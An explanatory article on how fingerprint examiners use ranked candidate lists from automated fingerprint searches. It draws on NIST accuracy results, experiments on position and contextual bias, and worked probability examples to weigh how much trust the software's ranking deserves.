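# How experts rely on algorithmic candidate lists in high-stakes judgments

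## What does an automated fingerprint search give the examiner?

Fingerprint examiners compare the ridge patterns in two prints to decide whether the same finger made both. One is usually a latent print, a partial and often unclear print that an unknown person left on a surface. The other is an exemplar, a print that an official took from a known person, for instance after an arrest. When the police have no suspect, they use an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), software that searches a database of millions of exemplars for those most similar to the latent print.

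The software returns a candidate list, a set of possible matches in order of similarity. The examiner should then judge each candidate independently, ignoring the ranking. Many experts now use machine output in a similar way, including those who check face recognition matches, security alerts and AI outputs. Fingerprint examination has the longest record of how well this works in practice.

### From the crime scene to the search

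When a burglar touches a window pane, a technician can bring out the print with powder or chemicals and photograph it. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Background for the Office of the Inspector General's Analysis of Fingerprint Issues*, part of a review of an FBI misidentification, describes three levels of detail that an examiner can see in such a photograph. Level 1 is the overall pattern, a loop, whorl or arch, which many fingers share. Level 2 is the paths of individual ridges, especially the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, which examiners call minutiae. Level 3 is the finer detail of a ridge, the shape of its edges and the position of its pores.

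A full fingerprint has 75 to 175 minutiae, according to the Inspector General. A latent print shows only some of them, since it may cover perhaps a fifth of the full print, and some of the minutiae it shows are false. Pressure changes the apparent width of ridges, and a sliding finger smears them. Some powders and chemicals fill small gaps, so a ridge that ends on the skin seems to fork in the photograph. Others make a continuous ridge look broken.

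The next steps vary by agency, but Gibb and Riemen (2023) describe a typical sequence in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. The examiner first decides whether the print is good enough to search. If the police have a suspect whose prints are on file, the examiner compares those by hand and turns to the AFIS only if that comparison produces no identification. The examiner then uploads the latent print, usually turns it upright, and may tell the system which finger or which part of the palm to search.

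Before the system can search, the print must be encoded as a map of the relative positions of its minutiae. An examiner can mark the minutiae by hand, the software can extract them, or the two can share the work. Gibb and Riemen cite an earlier test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which software encoded prints about as well as trained examiners and the two methods complemented each other. With the best current software, the methods no longer seem to complement each other. In NIST results from July 2026, a program from the Slovak company Innovatrics searched 285 latent prints from FBI cases. It failed to rank the true source first for 60 prints when given only the features that FBI examiners had marked, and for 2 when given only the image. Adding the examiners' features to the image made no difference.

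### Why the search returns a list

The software compares the encoded print with the stored exemplars and computes a similarity score for each candidate. The score determines the candidate's place on the list. It isn't a probability, and its scale varies between programs. On one set of FBI prints, a cut-off of about 2.3 million in the Innovatrics program was as strict as one of 0.30 in a program from another company, ROC. Examiners typically compare the top 10 to 20 candidates, according to Gibb and Riemen.

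The software could instead declare a match whenever a score exceeds a set threshold. This works well for searches with full sets of deliberately taken prints. NIST's *Neurotechnology+0106 FRIFTE E1N Report Card*, from May 2026, covers ten-finger searches of a database of 5 million people. With the threshold high enough that at most one search in a thousand raised a false alarm (a score above the threshold although the person was not in the database), the software still missed only 0.04% to 0.06% of the people who were in the database.

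NIST also tested the Innovatrics program on 2,272 latent prints from a research challenge, all of which certified examiners had judged fit for an automated search. At a threshold that produced one false alarm per hundred searches, the program missed 32% of the true sources. NIST's *Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT)* (2026) reports that the ROC program missed half. A lower threshold finds more true sources but also produces more false alarms, and the examiner who receives the candidate list has to tell them apart.

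A search without a threshold also never returns an empty list. If the police have never taken the burglar's fingerprints, the system still ranks the exemplars it has and puts one of them first.

### How often the true source is on the list

The table compares NIST's newest published results for the Innovatrics program, which searched a database of about 1.6 million people, with the ten-finger searches. It counts only searches in which the true source was in the database.

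| Prints searched | True source not at rank 1 | Not in the top 10 | Not in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 516 latent prints from solved FBI cases | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 5,257 latent prints from the US Defense Department | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 2,272 latent prints from a research challenge | 25.1% | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| Full sets of ten fingers (another company's software, 5 million people) | 0.2% to 0.3% | about 0.05% | about 0.05% |

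At rank 1, searches with even the easiest latent prints miss at least five times as often as searches with ten-finger sets, even though the latent database is a third of the size. ROC's miss rates for the same three latent sets are 1.9%, 3.3% and 33.7%, so the hard set is hard for more than one program.

NIST gives no reason for the gap between the latent sets, but selection probably explains part of it. FBI examiners had confirmed the source of every print in the FBI set, which leaves out prints that nobody could match. The research prints came from known participants, so their source was presumably on record whether or not a search could find it. If selection is part of the reason, a laboratory should expect to miss more than 2% or 3% of the sources in its unsolved cases, perhaps many more.

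There are other reasons to read the top figures as a ceiling. NIST (2026) stresses that it tests algorithms, which may behave differently inside a working system. It ranks the Innovatrics program first of 22, with the true source at rank 1 for 99.3% of the 285 FBI prints, but an average search took 3 hours and 21 minutes. A program from the French company IDEMIA came tenth, with 96.1% and a search time of 2 minutes, and one from the Czech company Papil11 came sixteenth, with 90.2%. Gibb and Riemen estimate that police forces keep an AFIS for 6 to 10 years, so many examiners work with software much older than the programs tested. They also estimate that a difference of three percentage points means 300 fewer identifications a year for an agency with 10,000 latent prints a year. That assumes every source is in the database, so the real number is lower, though still large.

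The table also shows that the lower ranks contain few of the true sources. Of the 158 Defense Department prints whose source was not at rank 1, the program put 25 sources at ranks 2 to 10 and left 117 off the list of 100. With good software, the true source is usually either at rank 1 or missing from the list. An examiner who works with such lists for years will find nearly all of their matches at the top, and has some reason to expect the next one there too.

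### Why the true source may be missing

A candidate list may omit the person who left the latent print, most simply because the police have never taken that person's fingerprints. In other cases the exemplar is on file but is poor because the finger had a burn, a cut or a bandage when the official took the print. Software sometimes can't process a stored image. The Innovatrics program, for example, failed on 12 of the 5,289 exemplar images in the Defense Department set. The search can also miss the person because the examiner or the software marked a false feature on the latent print, or because the examiner told the system to search the wrong finger.

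Examiners can try to fix the last kind of failure by searching again. Gibb and Riemen describe how examiners copy the latent print, encode it in several different ways and search with each version, or split a large palm print into smaller areas and search with each. Every new search may bring the source onto the list, but it also adds another set of wrong candidates to compare.

These absences matter for how far anyone should trust the top candidate. A 98% hit rate does not mean that the candidate at rank 1 is the source 98% of the time, because the tests count only searches in which there was a source to find. The chance that the top candidate is the right one is

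*share of searched prints whose source is in the database × hit rate at rank 1.*

The first factor is the base rate, which here is the share of searched prints that come from people in the laboratory's database. If half do, a 98% hit rate makes the top candidate right 49% of the time. If a fifth do, the top candidate is right just under 20% of the time. Since a latent print has one source, nearly all the other candidates on a list of 20 are wrong, even though the software picked each one for its resemblance to the latent print. The most deceptive of these are known as close non-matches.

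### From the list to a reported conclusion

For the comparison itself, the FBI and many other laboratories use a four-step procedure: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification (ACE-V).

During the analysis, the examiner studies the latent print alone, decides whether it is fit for comparison and establishes which features are really there. If a ridge stops in the middle of the burglar's print and the neighbouring ridges bend in to fill the space, the ridge probably ends on the skin as well. If the neighbouring ridges run straight on, the gap is more likely a flaw in the impression. The examiner should settle such points before looking at any exemplar, because a clear exemplar can lead the examiner to see features in a murky latent print that aren't there.

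During comparison, the examiner places the latent print next to a candidate's exemplar and looks for features that agree or disagree in kind and position. During evaluation, the examiner decides what conclusion they support. During verification, a second examiner reviews the case. In many laboratories, the second examiner already knows the first one's conclusion, though blind verification withholds it. The conclusion then goes into a report to the investigators.

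Examiners are supposed to finish their analysis of the latent print before they see the exemplar, but several told the Inspector General that in practice they move back and forth, and may revise their reading of the latent print once they have seen the exemplar. Some revision is reasonable, as an exemplar can draw attention to a real feature that the examiner had overlooked, but it weakens the protection that the separate analysis was meant to give. Automatic encoding could weaken it further. An examiner who marks the minutiae by hand for the search has committed to a reading before any candidate appears, while one who uploads the unmarked image may see the candidates before analyzing the print. Hand marking may therefore be worth keeping even if it adds nothing to the accuracy of the best software.

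An examiner can reach four conclusions. During the analysis, the examiner may judge a latent print to be of "no value", meaning that it has too little reliable detail to compare. The other three conclusions concern a pair of prints: identification (same source), exclusion (different sources) and inconclusive. Whether a conclusion is an error depends on whether the pair is mated (from the same finger) or nonmated (from different fingers).

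| Conclusion | Mated pair | Nonmated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Correct | Error: false identification |
| Exclusion | Error: false exclusion | Correct |
| Inconclusive | No false statement, but a missed identification | No false statement, but a missed exclusion |
| No value | No comparison takes place | No comparison takes place |

NIST's *Latent Print Examination and Human Factors* (2012), by a working group of examiners, psychologists, statisticians and lawyers, likewise treats the examiner's task as a classification with the option of not deciding. A false identification can put an innocent person under suspicion of the burglary, while a false exclusion of the burglar's exemplar may never come to light, because the case looks like any other fruitless search. If the software left the burglar off the list, the case stays unsolved even if the examiner correctly excludes every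 candidate.

### Three ways a list could mislead

Automation bias is a tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. For example, the first candidate for the window print might have a far higher score than the second, and the examiner might identify this person from a few agreeing minutiae. If a detective had brought in the same exemplar, the examiner would have asked for more. The ridges are the same in both cases, so the examiner has used the score in place of further agreeing minutiae. The test results show that some trust in the ranking is justified, so only the excess trust is bias.

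Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence so that it fits what one already expects. For example, an examiner might see a clear fork in the candidate's exemplar, go back to a smudge at the same place in the latent print, and now see a fork there too. A detective's remark that the suspect has confessed could create the same expectation as a high score from an automated search.

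A position effect is a change in a person's judgment of an item caused by its place on a list. Suppose the examiner glances at the burglar's exemplar at rank 9 and excludes it, but would have identified it at rank 1. That difference is a position effect whatever its cause. The examiner may have trusted the software's order too much, which is automation bias, or may have been tired after eight wrong candidates. If the laboratory shuffled the list and hid the scores, the examiner could no longer rely on the software's ranking, but would still be tired by the ninth exemplar.

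## Does a print's place on the list change what examiners decide?

A laboratory can't tell from its casework records whether a print's place on the list changes what examiners decide. Its examiners may well miss more true matches at rank 9 than at rank 1, but the software tends to rank a true match lower when the latent print is smudged or covers little of the finger, and such a print is hard to match at any rank. To separate the effect of rank from the effect of the print, researchers have to move the true match to different places on the list and see whether examiners' conclusions change.

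The cognitive psychologist Itiel Dror and the fingerprint examiner Kasey Wertheim tested this with working examiners. They reported the results to the US Justice Department in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), then published them with colleagues in a journal article, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012).

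### How the experimenters moved the match

The experimenters gave 23 latent print examiners 3,680 candidate lists, an average of 160 each, as part of the examiners' normal casework. Each list had 15 candidates, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. Some lists included a match for the latent print, and the rest had only wrong candidates. The experimenters put the match at the very top of the list, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom.

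As long as easy and hard prints were spread evenly over the four places, a match at the bottom was no harder to recognise than one at the top, so any difference in how examiners treated them was probably due to their place on the list. The lists without a match also matter, because an examiner who knows that every list contains the answer can pick the most similar candidate and usually be right, whereas in casework "none of these" is often the correct response.

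Another strength is that the examiners received the lists with their daily casework. Professionals who know they are being tested may take more care than they do in routine work, so results from casework are closer to how examiners usually behave.

### What changed with the position

An examiner could miss the match by excluding it or by calling the comparison inconclusive, which Dror and colleagues call a "false inconclusive". The match's position on the list affected both kinds of miss. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), which describes the experiment before testing a similar idea with faces, reports that examiners more often identified the print at the top of the list, whether or not it was the match.

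An inconclusive result does less harm than a false exclusion, which removes the right person from the case. After an inconclusive result, a colleague can still compare the prints again, or the police can take a better exemplar.

The examiners were also more likely to make false identifications at the top of the list, sometimes when the true match was further down. An examiner who makes that mistake implicates the wrong person and misses the right one. If the examiner stops at the first identification, nobody compares the true match.

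The evidence for a position effect is weaker for false identifications than for misses. The experimenters chose where to put the match, so the print itself doesn't explain why examiners would miss it more often in one position than in another. If the experimenters moved only the match and left the other candidates in the software's order, the wrong candidates that most resembled the latent print would be near the top. Examiners would then make more false identifications there even if they ignored the ranking.

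*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that the experimenters randomized the order of the results, which would rule out the second explanation. But Dror and colleagues, who ran the study, describe manipulating the position of the matching print, which would not rule it out. On their description, the finding that false identifications cluster at the top of the list is solid, but position may be only part of the cause. An experiment that moved a single wrong candidate up and down the list would settle the matter.

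### Comparison time and scores

Dror and Wertheim report that position affected examiners "especially for lower comparison time". This most naturally means that the effect was stronger in quick comparisons. It could also mean that examiners spent less time on the match in some positions than in others, and according to the later account, they did spend more time on whichever print was at the top. Both may be true. An examiner who expects the match to be first would study that candidate closely and skim the rest, and skimming makes it easy to overlook the agreement in a poor latent print.

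Slower work might not fix the problem. The experimenters set the positions, but examiners choose their own pace in normal casework, and they may spend less time on a pair because it looks unlikely to match. In that case, the short comparison results from the judgment rather than causing it.

The scores of the matching prints made no difference to the examiners. If the position effect came from trust in the software, we would expect the scores to matter too, since they are the software's own measure of resemblance. One explanation is that examiners find a rank easier to interpret than a score that isn't a probability. Another is that examiners may tire as they work down the list, regardless of what they think of the software.

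An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by leaving the ranks visible and asking half of the examiners to start from the bottom of the list. Those examiners would still favour rank 1 if they trust the software, but would favour rank 15 if they simply tire. The null result for scores may also be specific to fingerprint examiners, since random scores next to photographs of faces did sway the lay participants in the later study.

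### How far to trust the result

For a claim about examiners in general, the sample size is the 23 examiners, not the much larger number of comparisons. Repeated decisions by one examiner resemble each other, so 160 lists from one person reveal less about the profession than about that person. The error totals could look the same whether three or four hurried people made most of the errors or all 23 shared a mild tendency to make them.

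A second difficulty is that trained examiners seldom make false identifications. If they had made one per 500 lists, for example, the whole experiment would contain about seven, and moving two or three to a different part of the list could change the pattern. Misses are more common, so the findings about false exclusions and false inconclusives are more reliable. The published summaries give the direction of each effect but not its size, which a laboratory would need to work out how many identifications it is losing.

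The results also come from single examiners, without the verification that would normally follow. A second examiner might well catch a false identification from the top of the list. But if a laboratory verifies only identifications, nobody rechecks a match that the first examiner wrongly excluded at rank 14.

The effect may be stronger in today's casework than in the experiment, for two reasons. First, the experimenters put matches near the bottom of the list far more often than a real search does, and examiners who kept finding them there may have learned to look harder. Second, software has improved since 2011. When the programs in NIST's recent tests found the true source, they nearly always put it at rank 1, so an examiner who uses such a program sees a match at rank 14 even less often. Both reasons are guesses about how people learn from lists, and a new experiment with current software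 could test them.

Even so, the central finding is credible. Working examiners judged the same kind of print differently depending on its position on the list, so they don't always follow the procedure of judging each candidate independently. Whether following it would improve their decisions in practice is a separate question.

### Why the rank is evidence

The experimenters placed matches where real software rarely places them. Examiners who had learned from years of casework that matches usually come first were bound to do worse on such lists. The experiment shows that examiners respond to position, but it can't show that this makes their decisions worse on ordinary lists.

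Suppose that the source of a latent print is in a laboratory's database in 40% of searches, and that when it is, it always appears on the list of 20 candidates and ranks first 95% of the time. The first candidate then has a 38% chance of being the source (0.40 × 0.95). If the other 5% of sources are spread evenly over the remaining 19 places, the tenth candidate has about a 0.1% chance (0.40 × 0.05 ÷ 19). Before comparing the prints, the examiner therefore has reason to think the first candidate is about 360 times as likely as the tenth to be the source.

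Next comes the comparison. Suppose the two prints agree to a degree that is 10,000 times as common among mated pairs as among nonmated pairs. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio, and it combines with the starting chance as follows:

*odds after the comparison = odds before the comparison × likelihood ratio.*

The odds that the first candidate is the source of the print are 38 to 62 before the comparison and about 6,100 to 1 after it. For the tenth candidate, the same agreement gives odds of only 10.5 to 1, so about 9% of such identifications would be wrong. An examiner who requires the same amount of agreement at every rank therefore accepts very different risks of error.

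Ruling out the first nine candidates raises the tenth candidate's chance of being the source only from 0.1% to 0.17%, because the most likely explanation for nine wrong candidates is that the source isn't in the database.

Real searches list the correct source less often than the example assumes. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, reports that the Quality Division of the Houston Forensic Science Center inserted 376 prints into 144 blind test cases over two years. When examiners searched these prints in their AFIS, the correct source appeared in the top ten only 41.7% of the time, below the 53.4% expected from the prints' quality (CSAFE, 2025). If sources in the database reached the example's list at that rate, the first candidate's chance would fall from 38% to about 16%. The first candidate would still be 360 times as likely as the tenth to be the source, since both chances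 would fall by the same proportion. But an examiner who remembers only that "hits come first" would badly overestimate how often the first candidate is a hit.

Scores can be more informative than ranks. *Next Generation Identification system* (Tom, Knorr and Davis, 2022) reports that in validation studies of the FBI's AFIS, the best indicator that the first candidate was the true source was the difference between its score and the second candidate's. When the difference was 1,200 or more, the first candidate was the source in 99.3% of trials. The difference is plausibly more informative than rank because every list has a first candidate, even when the source is absent. In that case, the top two are both strangers whose prints happen to resemble the latent print, so their scores will usually be close together.

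The size of the top score also helps show whether the source is in the database. ID Tech Wire (2026), a trade publication, reports that the Innovatrics program had a miss rate of 4.85% on the Defense Department prints in NIST's test, at a threshold that produces one false alarm per hundred searches. A score above that threshold is about 95 times as common when the source is in the database as when it isn't. Such a score would raise the chance that the source is in the database from the example's base rate of 40% to 98%.

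The examiners in Dror and Wertheim's study responded to the match's position on the list and ignored its score. If scores in their system were as informative as in these newer ones, the examiners were using the cruder signal, which is hard to justify.

### Using rank to decide where to look

Laboratories already use rank to decide how many candidates to compare. Noblis (2025), a research organisation, quotes a laboratory that used to compare 20 per search. It found that comparing ranks 11 to 20 doubled the work on every search without a hit, and that each hit in those ranks took far more comparisons than usual, so it cut the list to ten. Its hit rate per search fell a little, but its total hits rose substantially because examiners had time for many more searches.

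In the worked example, the first candidate is the print's source in 3,800 of 10,000 searches, or one for every 2.6 comparisons. Ranks 11 to 20 include about 105 sources among 100,000 candidates, or one for every 950 comparisons.

Using rank to decide which candidates to compare is much less contentious than letting it influence a conclusion. The laboratory knows it will miss some prints' true sources and can estimate how many, and it makes no claim about candidates nobody has compared. But the policy skews examiners' experience even further towards matches near the top of the list, because an examiner who never looks at ranks 11 to 20 will never find a match there.

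### When a lower threshold reduces errors

A threshold here means the amount of agreement an examiner requires before making an identification. Whether lowering the threshold is worth the extra false identifications depends on how many of the candidates at a given rank are true sources.

The table compares two thresholds, with invented error rates, over 10,000 searches under the same assumptions as before. With the strict threshold, an examiner identifies 80% of mated pairs and 0.01% of nonmated pairs. With the lenient threshold, those rates rise to 90% and 0.1%.

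| Candidates compared | Threshold | True sources missed | False identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidates: 3,800 sources, 6,200 wrong | Strict | 760 | 0.6 |
| First candidates: 3,800 sources, 6,200 wrong | Lenient | 380 | 6 |
| Ranks 2 to 20: 200 sources, 189,800 wrong | Strict | 40 | 19 |
| Ranks 2 to 20: 200 sources, 189,800 wrong | Lenient | 20 | 190 |

At rank 1, the lenient threshold identifies 380 sources that the strict one would miss and adds about six false identifications. At lower ranks, it identifies only 20 more sources and adds 171 false identifications. An examiner who is lenient with the first candidate and strict with the others makes about 445 errors, compared with about 820 for one who is strict throughout. So an examiner who is more lenient with the top candidate could be making fewer mistakes than one who follows the rules.

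Even under the strict threshold, 19 of the 179 identifications from ranks 2 to 20 are false, which is more than one in ten. With these numbers, an examiner who treats all candidates alike is too lenient with the lower-ranked ones, although the usual worry is leniency toward the first.

Adding up errors, though, treats missing a burglar as no worse or better than accusing an innocent bystander, which few people would accept. At rank 1, the lenient threshold identifies about 68 sources that would otherwise be missed for each false identification it adds. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, held that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. By that ratio the lenient threshold is still clearly better, but a legal system more concerned about false accusations could set the ratio above 68 and reject it.

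### The first candidate is also the best impostor

A more serious flaw is that the table assumes a wrong candidate is equally likely to fool the examiner at any rank, although the software sorts candidates by resemblance. When the source is absent, as in 60% of the example's searches, the first candidate is the print the software scored as most similar out of perhaps millions of wrong ones.

Dror and the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin raised this danger in *The use of technology in human expert domains* (2010). They argued that examiners had not adapted their working methods to the AFIS, and that searching a large database may turn up look-alike prints from different people, which could make mistaken identifications more likely. An examiner who compares a latent print with those of three suspects named by a detective will rarely see a very similar print from the wrong person, but an AFIS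 searches the database for the prints most similar to the latent. Gibb and Riemen also expect examiners to see more close non-matches as databases grow.

If examiners are ten times as likely to mistake a wrong first candidate for the source as the table assumes, false identifications at rank 1 rise from 6 to 62 under the lenient threshold and from 0.6 to 6 under the strict one. The lenient threshold then identifies only about seven more sources for each additional false identification, too few to justify it by Blackstone's ratio of ten to one.

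First place on the list makes it more likely that the candidate is the source, which favours a lower threshold. But it also makes agreement between the prints weaker evidence, since the software would have found a similar-looking print in any case, and this favours a higher threshold. Which effect is stronger depends on the base rate, the size of the database and how well examiners recognise close non-matches. Dror and Wertheim noted in 2011 that no guidelines existed on how examiners should adjust their thresholds for AFIS searches. Without guidelines, examiners who use the rank have to guess at the adjustment, and two equally skilled examiners may guess differently.

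### Counting the ranking twice

Even an examiner who guessed perfectly could mislead the people who read the conclusion. A fingerprint conclusion is supposed to rest on the two prints. In 2015 the National Commission on Forensic Science, a former US advisory body, urged examiners to "draw conclusions solely from the physical evidence". Detectives, prosecutors and jurors assume that examiners do this, and they combine the conclusion with whatever else they know. If they also know that the computer ranked this person first, and the examiner has already taken that into account, they count the ranking twice.

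We can calculate the size of the mistake for the same example. Before anyone knows the order of the list, each of the 20 candidates has a 2% chance of being the source, or odds of 1 to 49. Learning that a candidate is ranked first multiplies that candidate's odds by 30, to 38 to 62. Suppose the examiner then finds moderate agreement between the prints, with a likelihood ratio of 100.

| What goes into the assessment | Odds that the candidate is the source | Apparent chance of error |
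|---|---|---|
| The comparison alone | 2 to 1 | 1 in 3 |
| The comparison and the ranking | 61 to 1 | 1 in 62 |
| The comparison, with the ranking counted twice | 1,840 to 1 | 1 in 1,800 |

The examiner can truthfully say that 61 to 1 is the best estimate. But if a detective hears that an expert reached this estimate from the ridges, and then counts the computer's ranking as independent support, the detective will be about 30 times too confident.

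A similar overlap can arise in the examiner's own reasoning. The software ranked the candidate first because the minutiae in the two prints have similar relative positions, and the examiner then sees the same similarity when comparing the prints. Multiplying the odds from the ranking by the full weight of that similarity counts it twice. The examiner's likelihood ratio should cover only what the comparison adds to the software's result, such as the shape of the ridge edges or a minutia that the software misread. Unless it does, the calculations above are too favourable to the first candidate.

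The ranking still adds information. An examiner looking at one pair of prints can see how well they agree, but not whether someone else's print in the database agrees better. The software has compared the latent print with everyone's in the database, so its ranking carries some information about those other people.

A laboratory can keep the two kinds of evidence apart, so that the examiner judges the ridges without seeing the ranking and the report states the ranking separately. To do this, it could hide the scores and shuffle the list, as some practitioners advocate. Alternatively, it can let the examiner combine the two and say so. Both approaches avoid the overconfidence in the table's last row, provided the report's reader understands which one the laboratory chose.

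### Right for the wrong reason

Some examiners doubt that bias matters much when the conclusions are correct. In *Issues of Bias and Statistics*, the fingerprint examiner Glenn Langenburg grants that bias exists, asks "So what?", and weighs the risk of error from bias against the risk of lacking information. This is a reasonable argument to apply to candidate lists, because hiding a ranking that is usually right may lead examiners to miss more identifications than it prevents errors.

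In a 2014 exchange, Langenburg and colleagues and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka discussed examiners who are right for the wrong reason. Kukucka's contribution, *The Journey or the Destination?*, distinguishes how an examiner reaches a conclusion from whether that conclusion is correct.

Suppose two examiners each make 100 correct identifications. The first could have made all of them from the ridges alone, but the second would have called ten of them inconclusive if the candidate had not been first on the list. Both have the same error count, and a supporter of the second examiner can point to ten solved cases that would have stayed open if the examiner had relied only on the ridges.

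The first examiner's record is a better guide to future accuracy than the second's. Suppose the laboratory starts to search prints from minor thefts, where fewer of the culprits have prints on file, and the base rate drops from 40% to 10%. The first candidate's chance of being the source drops from 38% to 9.5%. The first examiner's threshold still produces the same rate of false identifications per wrong candidate. The second examiner still gives the first candidate the same benefit of the doubt, but that candidate is now more often someone unconnected with the case, so the error rate rises even though the prints are no harder and the examiner is no less skilled.

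The second examiner could correct for this by relying less on the rank when the base rate falls, but only if the laboratory knew the base rate. It can't learn that from its own results, because a search that ends without an identification looks the same whether or not the source was in the database.

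## Do case details and colleagues' opinions sway examiners?

A candidate's rank is one of several things an examiner may know besides the ridges. The examiner may read in the case file that the suspect has confessed or hear from a detective that the victim died, and an examiner who verifies a colleague's work often knows what the colleague concluded. Psychologists call all of this contextual information. They measure its effect by giving examiners the same prints with different background details and comparing their conclusions.

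### Old matches with a new story

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. Each had judged a pair of prints to be a match in a real case in 2000. About five years later, a colleague gave each examiner that same pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, in the Brandon Mayfield case. The examiners had agreed months earlier to be tested without notice, so the request looked like an ordinary one. They had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background information.

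One examiner again judged the prints a match. Three now ruled out a match, and another said there was too little information to decide. Charlton, who supervised a police fingerprint laboratory, had told Dror not to waste his time on the experiment, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

The experiment included only five judgments, and Curley, Munro and colleagues object in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* that it had no control group. Examiners do sometimes change their minds unprompted. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a retest in which examiners reached a different conclusion on the same prints about 10% of the time. At that rate, five examiners would produce four or more changes only about once in 2,000 experiments. Even if these pairs were so hard that examiners normally changed their minds 30% of the time, it would happen about once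 in 30. The result is enough to show that the story mattered, but the true rate of change could be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%.

The story also came close to giving examiners the answer. If a colleague says a pair is a famous mismatch, that is good evidence that it doesn't match, and examiners rarely get so strong a hint in casework. Despite the paper's title, none of the examiners made a false identification. All four changes were from a correct identification to an exclusion or no decision.

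### Confessions and alibis

Dror and Charlton tried milder stories in a second experiment, also published in 2006. Six examiners each re-judged eight pairs from their own past cases, four they had identified and four they had excluded. Two other examiners had rated half of the pairs as difficult. Four of each examiner's pairs came with no story, and the other four came with one that contradicted the earlier conclusion, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. Charlton's doctoral thesis, *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science* (2011), lists the results trial by trial.

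| Earlier conclusion | Story | Difficult pairs changed | Easier pairs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | None | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Identification | Suggests exclusion (such as custody) | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Exclusion | None | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Exclusion | Suggests identification (such as a confession) | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Examiners abandoned four identifications after a story, changing three to exclusions and one to "cannot decide". The only false identification in the 48 trials was of a pair with no story.

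Later papers tend to quote this experiment without its controls. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, for instance, reports that examiners changed 17% of their judgments after hearing of a confession or an alibi. That is 4 of 24, but examiners also changed 2 of 24 (8%) with no story, and none of the changes followed a confession. If the stories had no effect, at least four of the six changes would still fall among the story trials about a third of the time by chance. One examiner also made three of the six changes. The difference is larger among old identifications alone, 4 of 12 against 1 of 12, but chance would produce that about one time in six. On its own, the experiment is weak evidence that everyday stories affect examiners' judgments.

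The result is equally weak evidence that confessions are harmless. If a confession turned one exclusion in five into a false identification, twelve trials would still show no changes about 7% of the time.

Charlton suggests that examiners need less evidence to exclude than to identify, which would explain why most of the changes were toward exclusion. A custody record only has to make an examiner doubt some of the agreement between two prints, whereas a confession would have to make the examiner find agreement between prints that differ.

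### Murder or forgery

In a larger experiment, Lisa Hall and Emma Player (2008) gave 70 examiners from London's Metropolitan Police the same poor-quality fingerprint, supposedly from a £50 note. They told half that the case was a forgery and the other half a murder. As Pacific Standard recounts, 50% of the murder group said the details had affected them emotionally, against 6% of the forgery group, yet the two groups reached nearly the same conclusions.

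Dror objected that a story has its full effect only on people who believe it. Hall and Player replied that their examiners hadn't known the aim of the study. Stevenage and Bennett (2017), in *A biased opinion*, report another objection, that the participants could have talked to one another.

These objections may be right, but the result makes sense even without them. A victim's death isn't evidence of whether two prints match. It might make an examiner keener to solve the case, whereas a custody record or a famous error suggests a particular answer. Hall and Player tested the first kind of influence, and they used a single latent print, so their study of 70 examiners can't show whether examiners would have been easier to sway on a different print.

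Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, varied how much case information examiners received before comparing matching and non-matching prints. Withholding all of it, or only the irrelevant parts, had no detectable effect. Together with Hall and Player's result, this makes it doubtful that routine background about a crime has much effect on examiners' conclusions.

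### Knowing what a colleague concluded

A colleague's conclusion, unlike the type of crime, suggests an answer. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave 43 examiners six pairs of prints each. Of these examiners, 15 saw only the prints, 12 also saw conclusions supposedly from a trained examiner, and 16 also saw conclusions and case documents supposedly from an internationally recognised expert.

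The examiners who saw someone else's conclusions were more cautious, giving fewer definite answers than the control group. They also made fewer errors, four in 168 comparisons. Medical students who did the same task made 46 errors and tended to follow a wrong prompt. The conclusions therefore influenced the examiners, who didn't simply copy them. The examiners may also have been warier than usual because they knew they were in a study and had reason to suspect a planted answer.

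Stevenage and Bennett describe a smaller study in which six examiners verified conclusions while knowing who had reached them. The verifiers caught all nine false identifications but repeated all six false exclusions. Fifteen errors are too few to be sure that this pattern holds more widely, but if it does, verifiers who know the first conclusion are decent at catching accusations of the wrong person and poor at catching missed culprits.

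*Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) tested 109 American examiners and collected 659 of their decisions under biased conditions.

| What the examiner did | Ordinary conditions | Biased conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced another examiner's correct identification | 94.2% | 73.0% |
| Repeated their own correct identification | 94.6% | 93.2% |
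| Reproduced another examiner's false identification | 0% | 3.5% |
| Repeated their own false exclusion | 6.9% | 14.8% |

By far the largest change was that second examiners confirmed fewer correct identifications. Examiners' own earlier identifications changed very little, whereas those in the Madrid experiment collapsed. The percentages for repeated errors look worrying but probably rest on few cases, because errors are uncommon. All of the comparisons also assume that the prints in the two conditions were equally hard.

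To avoid making participants wary, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim (2013), in *Cognitive and contextual influences in determination of latent fingerprint suitability*, included test prints in what 24 examiners believed was casework. In one test, a line of text above each latent print gave a previous examiner's verdict on whether it was suitable for comparison. The examiners rejected 49% of the latents when the text read "Unsuitable" and 45% when it read "Suitable", a small but statistically significant difference.

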